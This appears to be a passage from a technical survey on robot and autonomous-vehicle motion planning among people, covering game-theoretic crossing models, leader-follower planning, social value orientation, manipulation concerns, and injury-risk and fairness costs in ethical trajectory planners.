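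The experiments above measured some differences that bear on this. Lin and colleagues found two quite different responses to the same stated risk among only ten participants. Li and colleagues' robot collided in 2.2 per cent of episodes when people walked at familiar speeds and in 24.3 per cent when most of them sped up, so it may also collide more often around anyone whose pace changes abruptly, as a child's does. But these are differences in behaviour and in crowds. Li and colleagues report coverage by scene and by moment, not by kind of pedestrian, and their simulated people are all discs of about the same size, whereas a wheelchair is wider and turns differently.

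A designer can calibrate each group separately, so that the radius for wheelchair users is based on past errors in predicting wheelchair users. The ranking argument then applies within each group. A 90 per cent set requires at least 9 past encounters with the group, and a 99 per cent set at least 99, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the ranked list of errors. A hospital could collect that many for wheelchair users, though perhaps not for children with a particular disability. The robot must also recognise which group a person belongs to, and if it gets this wrong it will use a radius calibrated for a different group.

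Adapting to each individual avoids the labels. Li and colleagues' method does this by keeping a separate ellipse for every pedestrian, but each ellipse starts as a circle and changes slowly. If the forecasts for one person are always wrong by 30 centimetres along her direction of travel, her ellipse takes about 34 observations, or more than eight seconds, to become twice as long as it is wide. Its overall size can adjust sooner, but only after misses. The robot has no past forecast errors for a child who runs out from behind a bed, so it must rely at first on settings that come from other people.

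## Planning with people who respond to the robot

Most of the planners described so far predict where people will go and then choose a motion that fits around the prediction. But what a person does depends partly on what the robot is about to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital robot has always waited for patients, and that 40 per cent of them step across because they see that it has stopped. If the robot uses this figure to score passing, it gets an expected cost of about 41, so it waits, and each new encounter confirms the figure. Perhaps only 3 per cent would step across if the robot edged forward where they could see it, which would lower the expected cost of passing to about 4.9, but the robot has no data on this because it has never tried edging forward.

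*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes the same problem in simulated traffic. A driverless car that only watches the driver behind it assumes she wants to go no faster than the car does, because she has had no chance to show otherwise.

### Freezing in a crowd

A robot that predicts people's movements first and then plans its own path can get stuck in a dense crowd. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

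Trautman and Krause argue that a robot can freeze in a dense crowd even with precise forecasts of each person's path, because those forecasts leave out how people would make room for it. They therefore give little weight to the explanation that uncertainty about each person's position grows until the possible positions cover the whole floor. If people walk with gaps of 40 centimetres between them and the robot is 60 centimetres wide, even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot contains no gap it can use. A person of the same width gets through because others slow down or turn a shoulder. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise concludes that a robot needs a model of how people jointly avoid collisions.

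Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict everybody's path together, including the robot's:

p(f_R, f₁, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(f_R, f₁, …, f_n) × p(f_R | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(f_n | z)

Each *f* is a path, *z* is what the sensors have recorded, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The separate terms describe where each party would go if it were alone. The factor ψ lowers the probability of combinations of paths that bring two parties close together. For every pair and every moment, it includes the term 1 − α exp(−d/2h²), where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and repeats the calculation.

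In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested the method in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, their robot completed 488 runs of six metres through lunchtime crowds. If the robot came within a metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
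|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions, with likely destinations | 126 | 63% |
| Joint predictions | 89 | 28% |
| Joint predictions, with likely destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner with separate predictions often crept along the walls. A simple reactive planner was always safe but stopped moving forward when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. People steering the robot by remote control had no unsafe runs.

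The table overstates the benefit of joint prediction, because a larger share of the joint planners' runs took place in sparse crowds. At the crowd densities in the separate planner's runs, the best joint planner's results imply an unsafe rate of about 32 per cent, still half the separate planner's rate. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. People had to notice the robot to cooperate with it, and patrons hardly saw the first version, so Trautman and colleagues gave it arms, a head and a sun hat.

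### A crossing game

Joint prediction assumes people will make room, but each person has their own reasons for doing so or not. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose the hospital robot and a patient reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and each can go or yield. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the robot's penalty and the second is the patient's.

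| | Patient goes | Patient yields |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes | 100, 100 | 2, 8 |
| Robot yields | 8, 2 | 10, 10 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. It is an equilibrium for the robot to go and the patient to yield, because the robot would raise its cost from 2 to 10 by yielding, and she would raise hers from 8 to 100 by going. The reverse is also an equilibrium. The other two combinations are not, because either party could cut its cost by changing its choice, from 10 to 2 if both yield and from 100 to 8 if both go.

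In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random. Let *p* be the probability that the patient goes. The robot's expected costs are

Going: 100p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 98p

Yielding: 8p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 2p

These are equal when *p* is 0.08. By symmetry, the patient is indifferent between going and yielding when the robot also goes with probability 0.08. At these probabilities, both yield in 84.6 per cent of encounters (0.92²), exactly one goes in 14.7 per cent, and they collide in 0.64 per cent (0.08²). Each has an expected cost of 9.84, which is higher than the cost of always yielding while the other goes.

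Game theorists call the first two equilibria pure and the third mixed. The costs alone do not determine which of the three will occur. The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. If the patient thinks the robot goes in only 5 per cent of encounters, her average cost is 6.9 if she goes and 9.9 if she yields, so she should always go.

The mixed equilibrium also changes strangely when the robot becomes more cautious. Suppose the hospital raises the robot's cost of a collision from 100 to 1,000 and leaves the patient's costs alone. The patient must now go with probability 0.008 to keep the robot indifferent, while the robot still goes with probability 0.08. In this equilibrium, people therefore yield more often to a more cautious robot, whereas real patients who knew about the change would have every reason to go first.

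### Planning with the mixed equilibrium

In *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) nevertheless plan with mixed equilibria. They object that using pure equilibria means assuming people will move exactly as predicted. Their planner uses the positions and velocities of nearby people to sample paths that each person might intend to take. It then repeatedly lowers the weights of paths that risk a collision with the others' likely paths, until the weights settle. The researchers prove that this procedure finds an equilibrium of a game in which everybody balances the risk of collision against departing from their intended path. Mixed equilibria are often impractical to find in arbitrary games, even with three players, but this game has a simpler structure.

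In 33 episodes with recorded pedestrians, averaging 44 people each, the planner hit one person, while the planner it was built on hit 37. A planner using an older model, which treats people as pushing one another apart, also hit one. The recorded pedestrians could not respond, so this result is mainly evidence for fast replanning. In 100 trials with five simulated pedestrians who did respond, the first planner collided in 18 per cent. A rule-based planner called ORCA never collided but took about two seconds longer on average. ORCA had an advantage because the simulated pedestrians also followed its rules.

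Sun and colleagues also tested the planner on a four-legged robot among four to ten real people. The robot completed all ten runs without colliding or freezing, but it moved at only half a metre a second, and the experimenters had told the people to treat it as a walking person or dog. They did not test another planner for comparison. The software considered at most five agents at once so that it could replan five times a second.

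### How people settle who goes first

Two people at a crossing usually follow a convention, such as whoever is nearer goes first, rather than choosing at random. If the robot and the patient are each nearer half the time, this convention gives both an average cost of 5, about half the cost of the mixed equilibrium, and neither gains by breaking it alone. "Whoever comes from the right goes first" would work equally well, and traffic law includes conventions of this kind.

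A convention helps only if both parties read the situation the same way. Suppose they disagree about who is nearer in 2 per cent of encounters, and in half of these each thinks it is the nearer one. They then collide in 1 per cent of encounters, more often than in the mixed equilibrium, although their average cost is still only about 6. A robot that measures distance to the centimetre may be more likely to cause such a disagreement than one that lets the patient go first when the distances are nearly equal.

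Signals can also settle who goes first. A robot can stop early and well back to show the patient that she may cross, or keep rolling to show that it intends to go first. But rolling forward works only if she sees it and believes the robot won't stop, and she can disregard it if she knows that every hospital robot brakes for people. Without a signal or a convention, even identical machines can get in each other's way, as Winfield's two robots did when they met head-on.

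### Planning as the leader

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, give the first move to the robot. A driverless car considers each plan *u_R* it could follow, works out how a human driver would respond, and chooses the plan with the best result for itself:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

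Here *x* is the state of the road, and R_R and R_H are the car's and the driver's rewards. Economists call such a game a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* defines the driver's reward as a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from lane boundaries and other cars. The researchers learned the weights from people driving in a simulator.

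A planner that treats a human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, whereas a leader-follower planner merges in front because it predicts that she will brake. Sadigh and colleagues' car also blocked two lanes to make a driver use a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first. The planner generated these manoeuvres because they changed the driver's predicted response, without anyone programming them individually. Sadigh and colleagues also report a user study suggesting that real drivers respond to such manoeuvres as intended.

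In the crossing game, a robot that acts as leader always goes, because it expects the patient to yield, which gives it a cost of 2 instead of 8. But a patient who has not noticed the robot, or cannot stop in time, will not act as a follower. If she fails to respond with probability *q*, going has an expected cost of 2 + 98*q*, so the robot still goes whenever *q* is below about 6 per cent.

A later version, by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, learns about the individual driver as it goes. It treats her as noisily rational and keeps a belief about her driving style or attention. Its reward for an action includes

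H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × progress towards its goal

where H measures uncertainty, so the car can gain by testing the driver. At a junction, for instance, it inches forward to see whether she will let it through. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues found that this worked significantly better than watching passively.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of people. If each person has five possible responses, ten people have almost ten million combinations of responses. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) therefore has each driverless car consider its influence on a single driver and treat everyone else's actions as fixed. This may be enough for a lane change, but in a crowd it leaves out how the people behind the patient react when she stops.

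### How much a driver cares about others

A single learned reward cannot distinguish a driver who lets others in from one who closes the gap. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, use social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people divide rewards between themselves and others. It is an angle φ in the formula

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

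At 0° a driver is selfish, at 45° she gives her own reward and the other party's equal weight, and at 90° she considers only the other party's. A driver with a negative angle wants to do better than the other party. Psychological studies classify roughly half of people as prosocial, near 45°, and 40 per cent as individualistic, near 0°.

A driverless car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. If an oncoming driver brakes, she lowers her own reward by 3 and raises the car's by 6. She weights her own loss by cos(φ) and the car's gain by sin(φ), so she brakes if 6 sin(φ) is greater than 3 cos(φ), which means that φ is above about 27°. The car cannot observe φ directly, so it predicts how drivers with different values of φ would move and gives more weight to the values whose predicted paths match what she does.

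Schwarting and colleagues make each prediction by solving a game in which every driver maximises her own utility given what the others do. They combine the mathematical conditions for each driver's best choice into a single problem and find a local solution, because the simplest approach, updating each driver's best response in turn until none changes, can take too many steps. Their inputs are the vehicles' observed movements and reward functions learned from recordings of a Los Angeles motorway.

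Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges from the same set of recordings. Modelling drivers as selfish players in a game reduced the squared position error by 5 per cent compared with a model that treated other vehicles as obstacles keeping to their lanes. Adding the best fixed angle for each driver brought the reduction to 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge brought it to 25 per cent. Most of the gain came from the angles, though the sample was small and covered only one kind of road. They tested the car's own driving only in simulation.

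The angle may describe a driver's situation more than her character. In one merge, the estimate for the driver already in the lane started near selfish, became prosocial as she dropped back, and returned to selfish once the other car had merged. A car that treated the first estimate as her character would have predicted that she wouldn't let anyone in. The estimate is also unreliable until the two vehicles begin to affect each other, which leaves little time to use it.

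Concern for others does not settle who should go first at the crossing, either. If the robot and the patient have the same angle, the mixed equilibrium gives:

| Angle of both | Each goes with probability | Both yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.08 | 85% |
| 45° | 0.05 | 90% |
| 90° | 0.02 | 96% |

The more considerate they are, the more often they both stand waiting.

Planning with larger groups remains difficult. In one of the recorded merges, Schwarting and colleagues let two cars interact and treated the other fifty as obstacles. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) notes that computing an equilibrium takes a long time. It also uses the social value orientation angle to make a car more willing to yield to a pedestrian.

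### Beliefs about beliefs

A patient's choice at the crossing depends on what she thinks the robot will do, which in turn depends on what she thinks it expects of her. The interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, represents such beliefs directly. As *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) explains, an I-POMDP extends an ordinary POMDP with probabilities for the other agent's preferences, abilities and beliefs. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) defines what a level-ℓ agent *i* must consider about agent *j* as

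is_{i,ℓ} = (s, b_{j,ℓ−1}, θ_j)

Here *s* is the physical state, b_{j,ℓ−1} is the other agent's belief one level down, and θ_j is the other agent's goal. The planning agent also needs models of how actions change the world and what each agent can observe. With these models, it updates its beliefs and chooses actions as in a POMDP.

In level-k reasoning, a simpler related model, whether the patient goes or yields depends on how many levels deep she reasons. A level-0 patient simply goes. A level-1 patient assumes that the robot is at level 0 and will go, so she yields. A level-2 patient assumes that the robot will yield, so she goes, and higher levels continue to alternate. If the robot mistakes a level-2 patient for a level-1 patient, both go. *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) cites an economic experiment in which people usually reasoned no more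 than two levels deep. This leaves fewer levels to consider, but the patient could still either go or yield. The robot can keep a probability for each level and yield if the chance that the patient goes is above 8 per cent.

With this approach, the robot chooses the best action given its beliefs, so there is no need to pick an equilibrium. The difficulty is instead in choosing the starting beliefs and the behaviour assumed at level 0. The 2011 framework's example is a version of the tiger game, a standard puzzle about doors with a tiger behind one of them, which is very different from a crowded ward.

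The computation can also become very large. Suppose the robot keeps five possible models of each other agent and reasons three levels deep. With one other person, it may need 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 models. With ten, each of whom also models ten others, it may need 50 + 2,500 + 125,000 = 127,550. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces the computation by sampling. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) assumes that the other agent plans as if it could see the full state, so computing time grows only polynomially. The 2023 work trains neural networks to approximate the nested reasoning.

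### Recalibrating when the robot's plan changes people

Conformal prediction, which uses past forecast errors to build a set around each new forecast, runs into the same circularity. When the robot keeps a larger distance, people respond differently, and the old errors no longer describe the new encounters. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) call this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning one that the robot causes. They alternate between collecting errors under the current controller and updating the controller, and they derive conditions under which this process converges.

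An invented example shows why such conditions matter. Suppose that when the robot plans with a radius of *r* centimetres, people respond in a way that requires a new radius of 30 + 0.5*r*. Starting from 45, the radius grows to 52.5, 56.3 and 58.1 and settles at 60. If people reacted more strongly and the required radius were 10 + 1.2*r*, it would grow from 45 to 64 to 86.8 and keep growing. The robot would back away further each time until it froze again.

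*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) combines repeated policy updates with a form of conformal prediction designed to tolerate the shift each update causes. This addresses a gap in the ordinary guarantee, but accounting for the robot's effect on people is a different problem from keeping up with people as they learn. If patients become bolder over several months, a radius that settled correctly in the first week may be too small by the third month, even though the robot's policy has not changed.

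### When people learn that the robot always yields

A patient who knows that the robot always yields should always go, at a cost of 2 instead of 10. This outcome is one of the pure equilibria and has the lowest possible total cost, 10, so a hospital may want a robot that always yields. But in a busy corridor the robot might never get across, and patients may stop looking. If the robot fails to detect somebody once in a thousand encounters, going is still much better for each patient, but a ward with 200 encounters a day would have a collision about every five days.

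A robot could discourage this by sometimes going regardless, but it would have to do so in more than 8 per cent of encounters, and the threat would work only because people might get hurt. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested delay as a deterrent instead. In their online game, a participant and a virtual driverless car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took.

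Eighteen people played twenty rounds against a cautious car that backed off whenever they took the bridge out of turn. Another 37 played against a car that started the same way but punished anyone who took the bridge out of turn in the next round. To design the punishment, Cooper and colleagues computed the strategy that gave the car the highest reward while limiting the participant's reward to at most two cents. The car blocked the bridge for 18 seconds and honked the whole time.

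Of the participants facing the cautious car, 16 took the bridge out of turn at least once, and all 16 did it again. In the other group, 31 did it at least once and 17 of them did it again, a statistically significant difference. In the first group, 32 per cent described their own driving as fair, compared with 73 per cent in the second.

The experiment is good evidence that people will exploit a cautious machine when each second is worth money and nobody can get hurt. It is weaker evidence about streets, where stepping in front of a car risks injury. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the horn may also explain part of the effect. Their car met the same person every round, whereas a car in a city would usually punish someone else for the last driver's behaviour, and blocking traffic could cause new dangers.

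Some people also showed restraint. About 15 per cent of participants never took the bridge out of turn, although doing so would have benefited them. In the cafeteria, the robot usually got through because people made room for it. One patron kept moving in front of the robot as it turned to find a way out, but he gained only amusement. These results do not show how often people would exploit robots on real roads or in hospitals, and that rate may change as people get used to robots.

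### Influence and manipulation

A robot that predicts how people will respond can also use them to increase its own reward. In the bridge game, the car maximised its reward by going first every time, whoever had the right of way. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* acknowledges that a car optimising its own reward can "implicitly manipulate" a driver. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* simulates a car that tests whether the driver behind it wants to go fast, then slows down so that she changes lane.

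Sadigh defends influence when it makes traffic safer or more efficient. People often influence each other on the road. A driver who edges into a lane is asking others to slow down, and they can see what she wants and refuse. A driver boxed in by a car has less choice, and one who brakes because a car moved as if to pull out has responded to a false signal. An objective that counts only the vehicles' final positions does not distinguish these three cases.

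*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a penalty for how much worse off the robot leaves the other driver than they could have been. In the crossing game, the patient's cost is 8 if the robot goes first and 2 if it yields, so going inconveniences her by 6. With a courtesy weight λ, going costs the robot 2 + 6λ and yielding costs it 8, so it yields if λ is above 1. The courtesy term also improved predictions of how real people drive. However, the right weight is hard to set, and the tests considered courtesy to only one driver, while slowing down to let one person in may delay ten people behind the car.

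## Measuring harm and sharing risk between people

The corridor examples have mostly given every collision a fixed cost of 100. A real planner needs to set the cost of each possible collision according to how badly it would hurt somebody. When several people are in danger, the designer also has to choose how to combine their risks.

### From speed and mass to a cost

Many planners for driverless cars define the risk to a person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

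R = p × H

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, measure H on a scale from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. They first calculate how much the collision would change each party's speed. For party A, the change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the two parties' relative speed, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a standing 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres a second and the car's by about 0.5.

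A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The term c_area depends on where the impact occurs. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people protected by a vehicle and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. H is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. If we use invented values of 4 for c₀ and 0.3 for c₁, and leave out c_area, the pedestrian's H is 0.24. If the car halves its speed to 5 metres a second, H falls to 0.07, which cuts her risk by about 70 per cent even if the collision remains just as likely.

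A planned path has a collision probability at every moment. Geisslinger and colleagues use the highest value of p × H along the path, because adding up the moments would count the same collision several times. The drawback is that a car that drives beside a cyclist for ten seconds gets the same score as one that passes in two, if their worst moments are equally dangerous.

### What an injury scale leaves out

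Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender. They also decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Because H is the probability of an injury above a threshold, a broken thigh and a death both count as serious injuries.

Leaving age out of the scale stops a car from treating an old person's life as worth less than a young person's. But a hospital robot using the same scale would keep the same distance from a patient with brittle bones as from a healthy nurse. A designer could let the robot use frailty to predict injury but not age to value lives.

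Injury scales also omit fear. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) describe a driverless car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead of her. The gap may be safe, but the people in her car may feel in danger.

Dignity and consent are harder to include because they concern wrongs as well as harms. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) point out in *Ethical risk for AI* that a reckless driver who hits nobody may do wrong without doing harm. If a designer adds a penalty for squeezing past a patient who has told the robot to stop, a large enough time saving will still outweigh her refusal. Consent can also make a risk acceptable. A patient may agree to let a therapy robot push her injured arm, but a visitor walking by has not accepted any such risk.

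### Animals in the cost

On a scale that measures only harm to humans, killing an animal scores 0. A car that uses such a scale may still avoid a deer, because hitting one could injure the passengers, but it has no reason to slow down for a hedgehog. Anyone who thinks harm to sentient animals matters in itself will find the scale inadequate.

In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving published rules that put the protection of human life first and require a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The rules do not specify how much delay or damage to the car is acceptable to save an animal, or whether a dog counts for more than a hedgehog.

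One way to follow the rule is to compare plans by human risk first and consider animals only to break ties, but exact ties almost never happen. Suppose that braking for a dog raises a passenger's chance of a minor injury by one in ten million and saves the dog nine times out of ten. A car that applies the order strictly hits the dog. If the car instead assigns a penalty to the dog's death, it brakes as long as that penalty is more than about a nine-millionth of the penalty for the injury. But with any such penalty, the deaths of enough animals could outweigh an injury to a person, which the commission's rule does not allow. A compromise is to ignore differences in human risk below a limit, which somebody has to choose, and let harm to animals decide between the remaining plans.

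### How people weigh their own injury against a stranger's

Most surveys about driverless cars have described accidents in which somebody is certain to die. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) instead varied the chance of serious injury. Participants recruited online in the United States programmed how a car would respond when five pedestrians suddenly step into the road in a tunnel. The car could swerve into the wall, which put the participant at risk as its driver, or drive on towards the pedestrians. Participants believed that three other owners were making the same choice, but a computer script made the others' choices.

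| Participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 94 | One risk level, the same for the driver and the pedestrians, from 10% to 90% | Fewer people swerved as the risk rose |
| 276 | The driver's risk and the pedestrians' risk, separately | More swerved when the driver's risk was low or the pedestrians' was high |
| 111 | The driver's risk; participants set the pedestrian risk above which the car should swerve | The threshold rose with the driver's risk but on average stayed below it |
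| 200 | What other people had supposedly chosen, with the driver's risk at 90% | More swerved when others had mostly swerved |

Most participants chose to swerve, but the first experiment shows that they were not simply minimising the expected number of injuries. If the stated risk applies to each pedestrian, driving on causes five times as many expected injuries as swerving, whether the risk is 10 or 90 per cent. Someone who minimised injuries would therefore swerve at every level of risk, and someone who gave her own injury six times the weight of a stranger's would always drive on. Yet some participants changed their choice as the two risks rose together. This rise accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation once differences between participants are set aside. In the second experiment, the driver's risk accounted for 33 per cent and the pedestrians' for 28 per cent, each measured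 separately.

De Melo and colleagues interpret the thresholds in the third experiment as a sign that people will accept a higher risk for themselves than the one they spare the pedestrians, but there were five pedestrians. To minimise injuries, a driver facing a 50 per cent risk should swerve once the pedestrians' risk passes 10 per cent. A threshold of 40 per cent would therefore still give her own injury four times the weight of a stranger's. The averages are also hard to interpret because they recorded "always swerve" as 0 and "never swerve" as 100. If half a group chose each extreme, the average would be 50 even though nobody chose that threshold.

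In the fourth experiment, one group read that 55 to 85 per cent of earlier participants had swerved, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and the other group read that 5 to 35 per cent had. People tended to follow the majority, but many swerved even when most others supposedly had not. This counts against an earlier prediction that owners who could program their own cars would all end up protecting themselves.

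Participants in these experiments were in no danger, and all of them took the driver's role. De Melo and colleagues suggest comparing their answers with those of people asked to imagine themselves as pedestrians. The researchers also expect answers to depend on why the pedestrians were in the road. The experiments show that the level of injury risk matters to people, but a driver's willingness to accept a risk is poor evidence of what would be fair to a pedestrian.

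### Why a total is not enough

Suppose that a robot cannot avoid hitting either a patient or a visitor. If it keeps going, it will certainly hit the patient. It could instead toss a fair coin to decide which of them to hit. With a cost of 100 for either collision, keeping going has an expected cost of 100, and so does tossing the coin:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

A robot that minimises expected cost is therefore indifferent, but many people think the coin is fairer because it gives the patient a chance. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to adding up utilities. It concerns ex ante risk, the chance of harm that each person bears before anyone knows who will be hurt. A robot averse to risk in the total number of people hurt would still be indifferent, because exactly one person is hurt either way.

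If the robot prefers to toss a coin and the coin picks the patient, it faces the same choice again between certainly hitting her and tossing. A robot that always preferred to toss would never act on the result. It needs to record that the patient has already had her chance, much as Winfield's rescue robot needed to record which of the two proxy humans it had set out to save.

Fairness can also conflict with the total. Here are two invented plans for passing three people, with each person's chance of the same injury:

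| Plan | Patient | Nurse | Visitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Second | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.36% |

The first plan has the lower total risk. Equality favours the second, because everyone bears the same risk. Priority to the worst-off also favours the second, because the highest risk that anyone bears falls from 0.3 to 0.12 per cent. Over a million such encounters, however, the second plan would injure about 3,600 people and the first about 3,000, so a defender of the second plan has to explain why sharing the risk justifies about 600 more injuries.

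The choice between the plans depends largely on whether the same person always bears the risk. If the three people take turns in the patient's place, the first plan gives each of them an average risk of 0.1 per cent per encounter, compared with 0.12 per cent in the second, so everyone is better off. A robot that equalises risk in every encounter can therefore leave everyone worse off than one that shares it out over time. But if the 0.3 per cent always falls on the patient because she walks slowly, she has good reason to object. On a ward, a robot could keep a record of the risk it has imposed on each patient. A city car seldom knowingly meets the same pedestrian twice, so it has no such record to use.

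### A planner with five principles

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) illustrates how a car shifts risk between people with the example of a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk, while moving towards the truck raises the risk to the car's own passengers, because the truck is much heavier. Passengers prefer cars that protect them, which gives manufacturers a reason to make cars drive closer to the cyclist.

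The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023 tries to share such risks fairly. It works in four steps:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each one.
2. It sorts the paths into levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is allowed only if there is no better option.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available level. This normally includes risk, travel time and comfort, but if no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
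4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step and then plans again.

The maximum acceptable risk is the first of the planner's five principles. It could, for instance, keep a car behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. The other four principles make up the risk cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
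| J_B | Lowest overall risk | The average risk of all road users |
| J_E | Equality | The average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J_M | Priority to the worst-off (maximin) | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability |
| J_R | Responsibility | The risk of those responsible for the danger, in proportion to their responsibility |

Each *w* is a weight. In the corridor, the first plan has an average risk of 0.1 per cent and an average difference of 0.2 per cent. The second has an average risk of 0.12 per cent and no difference. The planner therefore chooses the second plan whenever the weight on equality is more than a tenth of the weight on overall risk. The maximin term ignores probability, so it does not affect the choice if the possible injury is the same under both plans. "Worst-off" here means the person who could suffer the worst injury, even if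 somebody else is far more likely to be hurt.

The responsibility term is meant to reduce the weight of a person's risk if she helped to create the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for responsibility: breaking traffic rules, bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, and having had more room to avoid the collision, like the rear driver in a rear-end crash. They hope the term will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. Each road user's responsibility stays below 1, so nobody's risk is ignored entirely.

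As written, however, their formula divides J_B by the number of road users but does not divide J_R. With ten road users, a responsibility above 0.1 would make the planner prefer paths that endanger the responsible person. Dividing both terms by the same number would prevent this. Deciding who is responsible is a harder problem. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is fleeing an attacker, and that a car may be unable to tell the difference. A small child who runs out has also broken a traffic rule, but few people would protect her less because of it.

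Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They left out responsibility because the simulated traffic did not react to the car, and they gave the other principles equal weights. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

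They then looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car bore about as much risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated accidents gave weaker evidence that the ethical planner protects vulnerable people, because total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The main evidence of protection is therefore the planner's own risk estimates, which it was designed to reduce. The comparison also does not show that equality or maximin helped, since a planner that only minimised everyone's total risk might have done as well.

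### When the principles conflict

The philosophers Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in the same journal later in 2023. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

Maximin is a plausible example of the first problem. Geisslinger and colleagues take it from John Rawls's theory of justice, which concerns how a society's basic institutions affect people's prospects in life. That theory does not imply that a car should minimise the worst injury a manoeuvre could cause, however unlikely the injury is. Suppose one path has a one in a million chance of an injury with H = 0.9, and another has a one in a hundred chance of an injury with H = 0.8. The expected harm on the second path is almost 9,000 times as high, but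 the maximin term favours that path because its worst injury is less severe.

The formulas also show how the principles can conflict. Suppose one road user faces a risk of 0.3 per cent and another faces none. With equal weights, the average risk of 0.15 and the difference of 0.3 add up to 0.45. If the planner can raise the second person's risk to 0.3 per cent, the average becomes 0.3, the difference disappears, and the sum falls to 0.3. As long as the possible injuries are equally bad, the planner chooses to endanger the second person, although this makes nobody safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Giving equality less than half the weight of overall risk avoids the problem, but the simulations used equal weights.

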